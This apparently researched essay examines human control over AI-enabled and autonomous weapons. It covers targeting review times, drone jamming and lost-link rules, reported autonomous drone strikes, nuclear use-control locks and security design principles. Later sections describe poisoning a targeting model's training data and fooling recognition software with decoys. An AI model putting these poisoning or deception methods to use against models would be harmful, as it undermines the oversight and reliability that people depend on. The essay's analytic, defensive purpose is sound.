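In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had used data about people's behaviour and contacts to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war the army had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them treat the list almost as an order. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

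At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. Checking for a male voice would remove the women among them, but could not distinguish a fighter from a man with a similar pattern of phone calls, which was the distinction the officers needed to make.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't inspect their records. But the army mostly described what its rules required, while the officers described what they did, so the rule may have existed even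 if the officers spent only 20 seconds on each name. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, and how many they rejected, would largely settle the dispute.

Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that in 2026 AI-enabled target selection let American forces hit an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in a short time, while the Pentagon was arguing with the AI company Anthropic over limits on military use. They also note reports of civilian casualties. The best-known system, Maven, was built by the American company Palantir and connects operators with sensor feeds and algorithms. JURIST reports that a Palantir executive called it "instrumental" to the American war effort in Iran. The executive has an interest in saying so, and the remark doesn't show which targets Maven proposed.

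### A thousand targets in a day

U.S. Central Command said that its forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one reviewer working alone without a break would have had about 86 seconds for each. No army would give this work to one person. With *n* reviewers on duty at any moment, *N* targets and *k* separate checks of each target, the average time for a check is

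*t* = 86,400 · *n* / (*N* · *k*) seconds

| Reviewers on duty | One check per target | Two separate checks per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | (not possible) |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |

With 12-hour shifts, the army needs twice as many people as the first column shows. A large headquarters could plausibly have a hundred trained reviewers on duty, so we can't tell from the strike rate alone whether the checks were careful or superficial. The average assumes that strikes came at a steady rate. If half of them came in the first four hours, ten reviewers would have had under five minutes for each of those.

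Much of the work may have been finished before the day began. Armed forces keep files on fixed targets such as air-defence sites and headquarters, and analysts may study a single target for months. If 800 of the 1,000 targets came from such files and needed no further review, a lone reviewer would have had just over seven minutes for each of the other 200. But files go out of date, so somebody has to check shortly before a strike that a barracks, for example, has not become a clinic. A fast campaign leaves less time for that check.

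Reviewers also spend time on proposals they reject. If they turned down two candidates for every one they approved, the 86 seconds would shrink to 29 per candidate. Central Command's total does not show how many candidates there were, how many came from software, or whether several "targets" were aim points at a single site. An outsider would need that information, and the date a person last looked at each file, to judge the human control behind the campaign.

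## When the radio link to the weapon is cut

Even with plenty of time, an operator can call off the example munition only if its reports reach the operator and the abort command reaches the munition. Both travel by radio, and the crew of the enemy radar have a strong reason to interfere. A weapon that can no longer exchange signals with its operator has a lost link. It can then follow only the instructions it received earlier.

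### How jamming separates a drone from its operator

A drone's receiver has to pick the operator's signal out of background noise. A jammer broadcasts more noise on the same frequencies until the receiver can no longer do this. The jammer doesn't need a stronger transmitter if it is closer to the drone, because in open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. With similar antennas on both sides, the ratio at the drone is

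jamming / signal = (*P*(jammer) / *P*(operator)) · (*d*(operator) / *d*(jammer))²

where *P* is the power of each transmitter and *d* its distance from the drone.

If a jammer beside the target radar and an operator 10 km away transmit at equal power, a drone halfway between them receives both signals at the same strength. At 1 km from the radar, the jamming is 81 times as strong as the operator's signal, and at 100 m it is nearly 10,000 times as strong. Radios that hop between frequencies or use directional antennas let the drone get closer before the link fails, but it still tends to fail near the target, where the operator would have taken a last look. Hills and buildings have a similar effect, because they block the line of sight between the transmitter and a diving drone.

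The drone sends video back to the operator. If a jammer drowns out the video, commands may still reach the drone, but the operator can't see where it is going. Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt because its signals come from about 20,000 km away and are very weak near the ground. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* calls jamming and spoofing the only efficient defence against drone attacks and puts the number of jammers along the front in the tens of thousands.

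Armies can respond to jamming with better radios, or with an optical fibre that the drone unreels behind it, although the fibre limits its range and can snag. They can also have the drone do some of the operator's work. IEEE Spectrum describes an optical navigation system that keeps a drone on its mission when all its radio and satellite links are jammed. Navigating doesn't involve choosing a target, but a drone that carries a camera and a computer to navigate can look for trucks if it is given different software. Jamming gives commanders a reason to install that software.

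### What a human has chosen before the link fails

Onboard targeting comes in three degrees:

- **Holding a chosen target.** The operator marks a particular truck on the video, and the software follows it until impact.
- **Choosing in the final stretch.** The operator sends the drone to a known place, such as a fuel depot, and the software picks a tank there.
- **Searching from launch.** The operator sets a target type and an area, and the weapon attacks whatever fits, as Harpy and the example munition do.

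A drone that picks one of two tanks at a depot is barely an autonomous weapon, and one that only keeps tracking a target its operator chose isn't one at all. The drone at the depot differs from a weapon that searches from launch mainly in how many objects it could mistake for a target. At the invented rate used earlier, four look-alikes per square kilometre, a depot of 0.05 km² would contain 0.2 of them on average, compared with 200 in the munition's search area.

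Most drones with AI in Ukraine have only locked on to targets and followed them. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, found in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) that AI helped with recognition, tracking and navigation, but that such systems typically did not find, select and engage targets by themselves. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"*, the Ukrainian major Danylo Polozhukhno likewise says that the drone locks on and follows the target over the last metres, which makes the operator's job easier, but that a human gives the final command.

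### Accuracy against a last look

The CSIS researcher Kateryna Bondar estimates that onboard guidance raises drones' success rate at hitting targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, as Breaking Defense (2025) reports. The same article describes the gain as "three- or four-fold", which fits only if the initial rate was near 20%. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* reports that the software takes over for the final 100 to 1,000 m.

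At a success rate of 15%, an army loses between five and six drones for every hit. At 75%, it loses one for every three hits. Some of the lost drones explode where nobody intended, so better guidance can also protect civilians. If a pilot loses the link when the drone is 500 m from a moving truck, the drone takes 18 seconds to cover that distance at 100 km/h. In that time, a truck moving at 40 km/h travels 200 m. Without guidance, the drone dives at a stretch of road the truck has already left, which may be empty or have something else on it.

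These figures support software that holds a target, because they measure whether drones hit what they were sent to hit. They are weak evidence about software that picks targets, which can choose the wrong truck and still hit it. In *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, Jaura (2026) gives the example of a drone that can cancel its attack when civilians enter the target area, and considers it safer than a weapon that nobody can recall. But if the link were cut, the drone would have to recognise the civilians by itself.

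The price of continuing without a link depends on how long ago a human last saw the target. Imagine that civilian vehicles pull up beside the radar at random, on average once every 20 minutes, and stay there. If the last look was *t* minutes before impact, the chance that at least one has arrived since then is

P(new arrival) = 1 − e^(−*t*/20)

| Link fails | Time to impact | Chance of a new arrival |
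|---|---|---|
| 100 m from the target | 4 seconds | 0.3% |
| 1 km from the target | 36 seconds | 3% |
| During the search | 15 minutes | 53% |

The operator in the earlier example needed 55 seconds to stop an attack, so a link that fails 36 seconds before impact removes a check that would have come too late anyway. But a pilot who is steering by hand and already watching the truck loses the chance to swerve, which takes only a second or two. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner says in *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* that a human pilot can hesitate or reconsider at the last moment, even from far away. The software reacts to the pattern it recognizes, regardless of who is standing nearby.

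### Rules for a lost link

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its link fails. The main options have different costs:

| Rule | Cost to the user | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The weapon must keep fuel in reserve, and a cheap jammer can send it home | Low, unless it crashes on the way |
| Wait for the link | It uses up search time and is easier to shoot down | Low until the fuel runs out, when another rule has to apply |
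| Land | The user may lose the weapon, and the enemy can study it | A live warhead lies on the ground |
| Self-destruct | The user loses the weapon | Blast and fragments, which matter more over a town than over a desert |
| Continue | None, if the target is still the right one | Nobody can call off the strike |

If the operator launched the example munition from 20 km away, it needs 12 minutes to fly home. That leaves 18 minutes of its half hour for searching, enough to cover 30 km² instead of 50. It also needs a way to navigate home if the enemy is jamming satellite navigation, and soldiers there who know how to handle a returning warhead. If the jamming is brief, waiting for the link to return takes less search time than flying home, but a ten-minute wait still uses a third of it.

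The table leaves out a tactical argument for continuing the attack. An enemy who knows that jammed munitions turn back will always jam them. If the munitions attack anyway, jamming no longer saves the radar, so its crew have less reason to jam and the link might survive more often. This effect is probably small in a war like the one in Ukraine, where jammers run against every kind of drone, not just one type of munition.

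How a munition responds to a lost link should depend on the stage of its flight. If it is still searching, it can wait a few minutes and then return, or destroy itself over an empty spot chosen by planners. If it has reported a match and received no answer, it should break off, because silence may only mean that the report never arrived. Continuing is easier to defend if the operator has seen the site and approved the dive, and impact is close.

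The traffic model can suggest how close to the radar the munition must be to continue after the link fails. To keep the chance of a new arrival below 1%, it may continue only if the link fails in the last 12 seconds, within about 335 m of the radar. In a desert where one vehicle passes each day, the same standard would allow more than 14 minutes, so the commander has to know how busy the place is. The standard covers only what changes after the last look, not a clinic that the operator failed to notice.

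### Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 drones in Libya are the earliest disputed case. The UN report that they attacked without a data link doesn't settle whether they chose their own targets, because a drone that holds a target its operator has marked also needs no connection for the last part of the attack. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, nobody confirmed any deaths from autonomous use. Given this and the manufacturer's denial, Libya is a plausible case but not an established one.

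### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 *New Scientist* published an account by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, of a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km to the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Kokhanovskyy, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

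Kokhanovskyy's words suggest that the operators chose to fly without a link: "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video". They had given up a last look at the target before the drones took off, and enemy jamming isn't needed to explain the lack of contact. Some retellings make it sound as if the link was lost. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says the drones cut their communications link, and Homeland Security Newswire describes them as "cut off" from it.

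The evidence is thin. It comes from one man in the drone industry, and Kyiv has not confirmed the test. РБК-Україна reports that his current company, Aero Center, was not involved. No video of the attack exists, so the conclusion that the drones killed the soldiers depends on what other drones' cameras showed later, in an area where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. Even if the account is right, two soldiers and a truck explain perhaps three of the ten drones, and nobody has said publicly what the others hit.

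Kokhanovskyy also said that everything the drones saw would be killed. If that is literally true, they had hardly any target profile, and the commander could protect civilians, wounded soldiers and friendly troops only by choosing the area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) points to the risk of friendly fire and of attacks on civilians, and notes that nobody knows how the drones' choice of targets compared with that of pilots. Главком reports that the test stayed a one-off because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but that officials were discussing whether to relax the ban.

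### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators thought the drone had picked its final target without a pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reconstruction, in which operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was then meant to find an object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank.

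The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia builds in large numbers. Several findings support the Ukrainian conclusion, but they differ in how much they prove:

- **No antenna.** Without one, an operator could not have steered the drone. But Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a preset route needs no antenna either. An explosion can also tear parts off, so the unexploded drones from other attacks are better evidence here.
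- **Radio silence.** None of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. That rules out live video to a pilot by radio, though a silent drone could still receive commands if it had a receiver.
- **A camera and a small computer.** The computer was a commercial Nvidia module that costs a few hundred dollars. It could have served only for navigation, and investigators did find stored images of the terrain on it.
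- **The code.** Ukrainian experts say it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is the strongest evidence, because a drone that only follows a route has no use for such a list.

Even the code shows only what a drone could do, not what it did on a particular flight. Investigators would need a log or recorded images from the last seconds of the flight to establish that. The findings also come from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the photographed modules were its own. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

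Russia has therefore very likely flown drones built to choose their own final targets, and it is fairly likely that this was one of them. It is much less certain that the drone had recognised a tank before it crashed. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) treats the matter as documented. Bondar was more careful, saying in Rzeczpospolita's account that, if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Bondar (2026) had already concluded in April that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and mentioned civilian casualties. Analysts had inferred the V2U's autonomy in much the same way, from missing communication parts, the onboard computer and the drones' behaviour.

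According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people who were sheltering below. The software did not mistake the three who died for a target. A pilot with a working video link might have flown over the building or noticed the people. But humans had sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a pilot who accepted that order might have continued anyway. Without the link, there was one less chance to prevent the deaths, though nobody can say how good that chance was.

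Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that in recent months Ukraine had tested a system that selects its own targets, using it against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. No deaths have been reported. These tests seem to conflict with the ministry's ban, unless the ban exempts experiments.

Cases like these will be harder to investigate if the technology improves. A piloted drone sends video home, and its unit may keep a log. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons with little or no data link may leave neither, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators could read the code only because the Russians had not encrypted it. Otherwise, they would have known only that the weapon had a chip and a camera but no antenna, which would fit a weapon flying a preset route almost as well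 as one choosing its own target.

Civilians and soldiers also lose a warning, because drone detectors work by picking up radio signals. Shortly before the petrol station attack, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian defence ministry, had reported a Molniya with only a camera and a computer. He told people that a drone detector would no longer save them, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Jammers don't work on a drone without a radio link either, so Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of netting. People have also propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the drones' image recognition. Even if the sheeting works, the drone may dive at the next thing that looks like a tank.

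## Making a weapon obey only those entitled to command it

The radio link that carries an operator's commands can also carry an enemy's. Armed forces have dealt with this problem longest in nuclear weapons, where a false command could destroy a city and the loss of a real one could leave a country unable to retaliate. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's nuclear handbook, sets the standard that insiders call the "always/never rule". A nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise.

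The two demands conflict, because most obstacles to misuse also hinder proper use. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force* (Borja, 2020) gives an example from America's land-based missiles. Maintenance teams use extra pins and manual switches to keep a missile from launching while they work on it. The Air Force could leave these in place every day, but then a team would have to visit each silo before a launch, which would take minutes to hours. The political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, thinks political leaders have asked the military "to do the impossible".

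### Locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960 Harold Agnew, a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited an air base in West Germany where German fighter-bombers carried American nuclear bombs. A young American soldier was guarding them. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Effort* (Burr, 2014) reports that Agnew asked the soldier what he would do if the German pilots ran out to take off without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew advised him to shoot at the bombs.

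President Kennedy ordered a better solution on 6 June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the government to buying "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands, including those in American hands. These devices, now called permissive action links (PALs), prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without entering a code. Some early versions were electromechanical locks that needed a preset number. Others were combination locks that covered a socket, and the bomb could not be armed without a plug in that socket.

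Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had listed four things such a lock might do, each technically harder than the one before:

- stop a single deranged person;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority in a crisis or in combat;
- make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

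Wiesner expected the available locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and to deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not fully protect against thieves, who might bypass them given enough time. Stopping thieves would require the weapon to destroy itself when somebody tried to bypass the lock.

Wiesner did not think the locks would make the weapons themselves less reliable, but a locked weapon is useless if the number doesn't arrive. The government could let commanders at any level hold the numbers. In an emergency it could release them to the American officers guarding the weapons, which would restore both the readiness and the weak control that existed before the locks. A PAL therefore lets a government choose between "always" and "never" without rebuilding the weapon, but the two still conflict.

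Later locks also disabled the weapon after too many wrong codes. If a code has six digits and the lock allows ten tries, someone guessing at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it. However, a flustered but authorized crew can disable the weapon by mistake.

For decades, the armed forces leaned towards "always" with their most destructive weapons. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Burr that Minuteman missiles had no locking codes until 1977. Blair also said that two crew members could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. He is the source of the well-known story that the missiles' unlock code was once eight zeros. In a message headed *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin objected that the story confuses PALs with "use control systems". The correction matters for the history of the PAL, but eight zeros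 would be a weak code for either device.

### Two people instead of one

The handbook's most important procedural safeguard is the two-person rule. It requires at least two screened people who understand the task to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104* (2013) allows exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security, but a war exercise does not count as an emergency.

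The same idea applies to approving an attack. Suppose each of two officers is available 98% of the time when a genuine order arrives, and wrongly approves 1% of false orders. If the weapon needs both officers' approval and they act independently, it is usable 0.98² ≈ 96% of the time, and they wrongly release it in response to 0.01² = 0.01% of false orders. Requiring the second officer makes wrongful release a hundred times less likely, but roughly doubles the chance that the weapon is unusable, from 2% to 4%.

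| Who must approve | Usable when ordered | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 98% | 1% |
| Both of two officers | 96% | 0.01% |
| Either of two officers | 99.96% | 2% |
| Any two of three officers | 99.9% | 0.03% |

Requiring any two of three officers to agree works better on both counts than relying on a single officer, though the army has to train, screen and trust a third person.

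These figures depend on the officers making their mistakes independently, and real officers don't. They read the same message on the same screen and have had the same training. The junior officer may defer to the senior one, and each may check less carefully because the other is checking too. If *p* is the chance that one officer wrongly approves, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

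P(both wrongly approve) = *p*² + ρ · *p* · (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, a correlation of only 0.1 raises the result from 0.01% to 0.11%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is about 0.5%, so the second officer prevents only about half of the wrong releases that one officer alone would allow. A convincing forgery correlates the officers' errors, because if it persuades one officer, it will probably persuade the other.

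Warhead designers try to build safeguards that fail independently. Two gates called stronglinks keep electricity away from the firing system, and each opens only for its own pattern of pulses. A human has to enter the first pattern, which designers must not store in the weapon. The second usually comes from sensors that detect the weapon's proper flight path. The Department of Defense allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear explosion per accident. Two gates that each failed in one accident out of a thousand would meet that limit only if they failed independently. Designers typically use two different kinds of stronglink, so that a flaw in one is less likely to affect the other.

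Sagan argues in *Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards may make a nuclear site less secure, for instance because any of them could be working for the enemy. Bunn replies in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that such effects are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not show that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. The arithmetic above supports Bunn as long as the correlation is modest.

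A backup meant to ensure that weapons always respond to authorised orders can also weaken the protection against unauthorised ones. On 23 October 2010, five launch control centres in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles for a little under an hour. Borja cites an analysis that traced the fault to one badly seated circuit card, which jammed the centres' shared line. The missiles could still receive launch orders by radio from an aircraft, a backup in case an attack destroyed the centres. The centres normally block that route, but they couldn't during the fault. Nobody sent a false order, and the weapons had other safeguards. But the Air Force had not made some of the changes that investigators recommended after a similar fault in 1998.

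### The same problem in shared computers

In the 1970s, many people began to share large computers, and designers had to stop them from reading or changing each other's files. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) collected eight design principles for this purpose. One of them, separation of privilege, is the two-key rule, which the paper illustrates with nuclear weapons.

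The principles concern how to build authentication and authorization, the two checks that every command has to pass, so that they are hard to get around. Six of them apply to the example munition as follows:

| Principle | What it requires | In the munition |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Users and programs get only the permissions they need | A technician who updates the maps can't change the target profile |
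| Complete mediation | The system checks every request | A new search area needs the same approval by radio as through the maintenance socket |
| Fail-safe defaults | Nothing is allowed without explicit permission | A command that fails the check has no effect |
| Separation of privilege | Dangerous actions need two keys | Only the operator and commander together can enlarge the search area |
| Open design | Security depends on secret keys, not on a secret mechanism | An enemy who studies a crashed munition still can't give orders to the others |
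| Economy of mechanism | The protection is simple enough to inspect thoroughly | A small separate program checks commands, apart from the software that recognises targets |

Open design matters more for munitions than for office computers because the enemy will recover some of them. If every munition contained the same secret key, the enemy would need to extract it only once. Digital signatures avoid this problem. The operator signs a command with a private key that stays at the base, and the munition checks the signature with a public key. An enemy who extracts the public key from the wreckage can't use it to sign commands.

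Another principle is that protection must be easy to use. In the earlier example, the operator aborted an attack on an airport radar with 17 seconds to spare. If logging in had taken 20 seconds, the abort would have come too late. Crews who knew this would probably leave the console logged in all day, open to anyone who sat down at it.

Designers can also set a different standard for each command. A false launch order may kill people, while a false abort usually wastes one munition, so it makes sense to require both officers for a launch but let either of them abort. With the figures above, at least one officer then carries out a genuine abort order 99.96% of the time, and a false one succeeds 2% of the time. This would be a bad rule for an interceptor protecting a ship, where a false abort can also kill.

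Testing cannot prove that the protection works. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that preventing *all* unauthorised use is a negative requirement, so designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. Testers can estimate how often a munition misidentifies lorries by showing it hundreds of them, but they can't estimate the chance of a break-in this way, because an intruder looks for a case they left out.

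### What inspectors can't see in the software

Protecting only a weapon's commands is not enough, because someone who can alter its software or training data, or influence what its sensors detect, may not need to give it any commands.

Inspecting the software is difficult because its source code may not reveal tampering. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained that a doctored compiler can add a hidden entrance to a program during translation and pass the alteration on to new versions of itself. An inspector could then read the source code of both the program and the compiler without finding anything wrong. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create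 yourself."

No army can follow this advice literally, since none makes all its own compilers, chips and cameras. Borja notes that companies in several countries may design, make and assemble a single computer's parts, and that a covert feature is almost impossible to detect once it is built in. Thompson's argument still shows that a weapons inspector must examine the machine code that soldiers will install, as well as the source. Engineers can also use compilers of unrelated origin and compare the results. This helps for the same reason as having a second officer, and it has the same weakness if both compilers share a flaw. A signature on the finished software shows who approved it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was harmless when they approved it.

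Keeping a weapon off the internet is not enough either. In 2008 a worm got into the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks, probably on an infected USB stick that an authorised user plugged in. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, also reached computers that had no internet connection.

Software that learns from examples is even harder to inspect, because it contains no readable list of rules. Kroll, Michael and Thaw (2021), in *Enhancing Cybersecurity via Artificial Intelligence*, describe "poisoning", in which an adversary changes the data so that the system learns different rules, possibly in a targeted way. In their example, a sender builds trust with many legitimate emails and later slips in spam. A poisoned targeting model might pass 600 trials without an error if no test object triggered the rule the adversary had planted.

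Least privilege also helps protect training data. An army can restrict who may add training pictures, record where each one came from, and keep the test pictures away from the people who supply the training set. These controls are harder to apply when the army retrains its software on battlefield pictures, because the enemy decides much of what those pictures show.

A weakness in one weapon may also exist in every copy. Eckersley (2018) warned in *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage*, a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that someone able to seize one drone with an automated targeting system might be able to seize all of them. Suppose an enemy has a 1% chance of finding a way into a given munition's software. If 100 munitions had unrelated software, the army should expect to lose about one. If they all run the same program, the average loss is still one, but the army has a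 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 100. Few armies could afford 100 different programs, but they can give each munition its own keys, so that a key stolen from one doesn't work on the others.

### The confused deputy

Someone can misuse a weapon's authority even if the commands, software and training data are all secure. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) uses a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, to explain how this can happen.

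Tymshare had a compiler that collected statistics about its own use. So that the compiler could save these statistics, the company gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the customers' billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

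The operating system had identified the compiler correctly, and the compiler did have permission. But the user chose the file, while the permission came from Tymshare. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it carried authority from both and had no way to keep the two kinds of authority separate. Its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody later gave the compiler the extra permission.

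An autonomous weapon can be misused in a similar way. An enemy who sets up a decoy transmitter in the example munition's search area chooses where the munition will strike, using the commander's authority. A lock does not prevent this, because every command was genuine.

Tymshare first tried to let programs switch between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By then the rule for opening a file had grown to contain fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy preferred "capabilities", unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user who had no token for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

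The closest military equivalent is an operator who marks one truck on a screen and authorises an attack on that truck only. The permission then can't move to a decoy unless the software loses track of the truck. But a weapon restricted like this is no longer autonomous. An autonomous weapon gets its authority from the commander and the identity of its target from its surroundings, so Hardy's remedy can't fully protect it. Mission limits reduce the damage by leaving a deceiver less authority to misuse. If the commander limits the search to 5 km² of desert, a decoy can draw the munition only to another point in that area.

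### Deceiving a machine's sensors

Armies have always used camouflage and dummy equipment, and the law of war generally permits both. Deceiving recognition software is different because the changes that fool it can be imperceptible to people. Eckersley gives the example of a model turtle with markings that made image-recognition software classify it as a rifle. People have produced such changes without seeing how the software works inside. In 2018 he considered the problem unsolved and advised armies to keep machine learning out of target selection. His assessment is eight years old, and engineers have since improved recognition software, so it can't show how easily someone could deceive a current weapon. The people in Zaporizhzhia who put plastic sheeting around their propane tanks hope to exploit the same weakness.

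Ordinary error rates are a poor guide to how a weapon will handle deliberate deception. In the earlier example, a camera-guided munition searching 5 km² for a truck that wasn't there had about a 10% chance of attacking one of the 20 look-alikes. If the enemy adds one decoy that the software accepts half the time, the chance of a wrong attack rises to about 55%. The software hasn't changed, and its 600 clean trials were conducted honestly, but they measured its performance on objects that nobody had designed to fool it.

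A second kind of sensor can help, much as a second officer can. Suppose the munition attacks only if its radio receiver and its camera both identify the object as a target. If each sensor accepts 90% of real targets and 30% of decoys, and their errors are independent, the munition accepts 81% of real targets and 9% of decoys. But an enemy who knows about both sensors will try to build decoys that pass both, so the sensors' errors will no longer be independent.

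Nuclear warheads also rely on sensors, but those sensors check for conditions that are much harder to fake. A ballistic missile's warhead arms only if it detects the expected journey out of the atmosphere and back, so a thief would practically need the missile as well. The example munition responds to a radio signal, which the enemy can imitate with a transmitter. Designers can borrow part of the nuclear method by keeping the fuse unarmed until the munition has detected a real launch and reached its search area. This protects the crew and anyone living along the route, but not people near a decoy inside the area.

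An operator with a video link may notice that an object the software has labelled a "truck" has no wheels, if they have enough time and are willing to contradict the software. An operator who sees only an icon labelled "truck" can't detect the deception.

### What auditors found in American weapons

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), published 43 years after Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, examined how well the Pentagon protected its weapons from hackers. At the time, the Pentagon planned to spend about $1.66 trillion on developing its current portfolio of major weapons. When it tested weapons under development, it had routinely found flaws that could endanger a mission. According to a summary in HSToday, testers using fairly simple tools took control of systems and mostly went unnoticed, partly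 because of poor password management and unencrypted communications, which are elementary failures.

Programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic. Nuclear safety engineers had met a similar reaction in the 1970s. Two scientists from Sandia, the laboratory that developed the PAL, showed officials circuit boards that had burned in nuclear weapons incidents, to illustrate how a fire might arm a bomb. Burr recounts that military officials felt there was already "enough safety", and that it took years for the briefing to affect how the armed forces deployed their weapons.

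GAO thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every programme and the tests did not cover the full range of threats. The Intercept's *An Entire Generation of American Weapons Is Wide Open to Hackers* (2018) reports that some operators saw warnings so often that they no longer reacted when testers simulated a break-in. GAO did not name the weapons, although its staff confirmed that they included nuclear systems, according to Borja. The findings therefore don't show how secure any particular autonomous weapon was in 2018 or is now.

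In a follow-up report, GAO (2021) found that the Pentagon was doing more cybersecurity tests but did not always write security requirements into its contracts. Some contracts had none when awarded and gained only vague ones later. A contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. GAO recommended guidance on how to write the requirements. The army could enforce little under a clause that merely asked for a "secure" munition, so a useful contract for the example munition would specify which commands need a signature, who may approve new software, what records the developer must keep of the training data, and how many kinds of decoy the testers will use.

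Repairs are also slow. One programme took months to install security patches that were due within three weeks, because it had to test them first. Autonomous weapons will be harder to repair quickly, since the ICRC wants a new legal review whenever a change affects how the software selects targets, and a repair that stops an enemy's decoy from working is such a change. Until the review is finished, commanders have to choose between using a weapon with a known weakness and doing without it. Designers can at least keep the program that checks commands separate from the one that recognises targets, so that an urgent repair to the command checks does not require a new review of target recognition.

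## Code that spread beyond its makers, and machines that react to each other

Control over where a program goes is separate from control over what it does there. A program that copies itself between computers may reach thousands of machines its author never thought of and leave them unharmed, or it may stay inside one company and wipe every disk. The best-known cases date from 1988, 2010 and 2017. In each case, the program followed its authors' instructions on networks they knew only in part, and no intruder had taken it over.

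### The Morris worm

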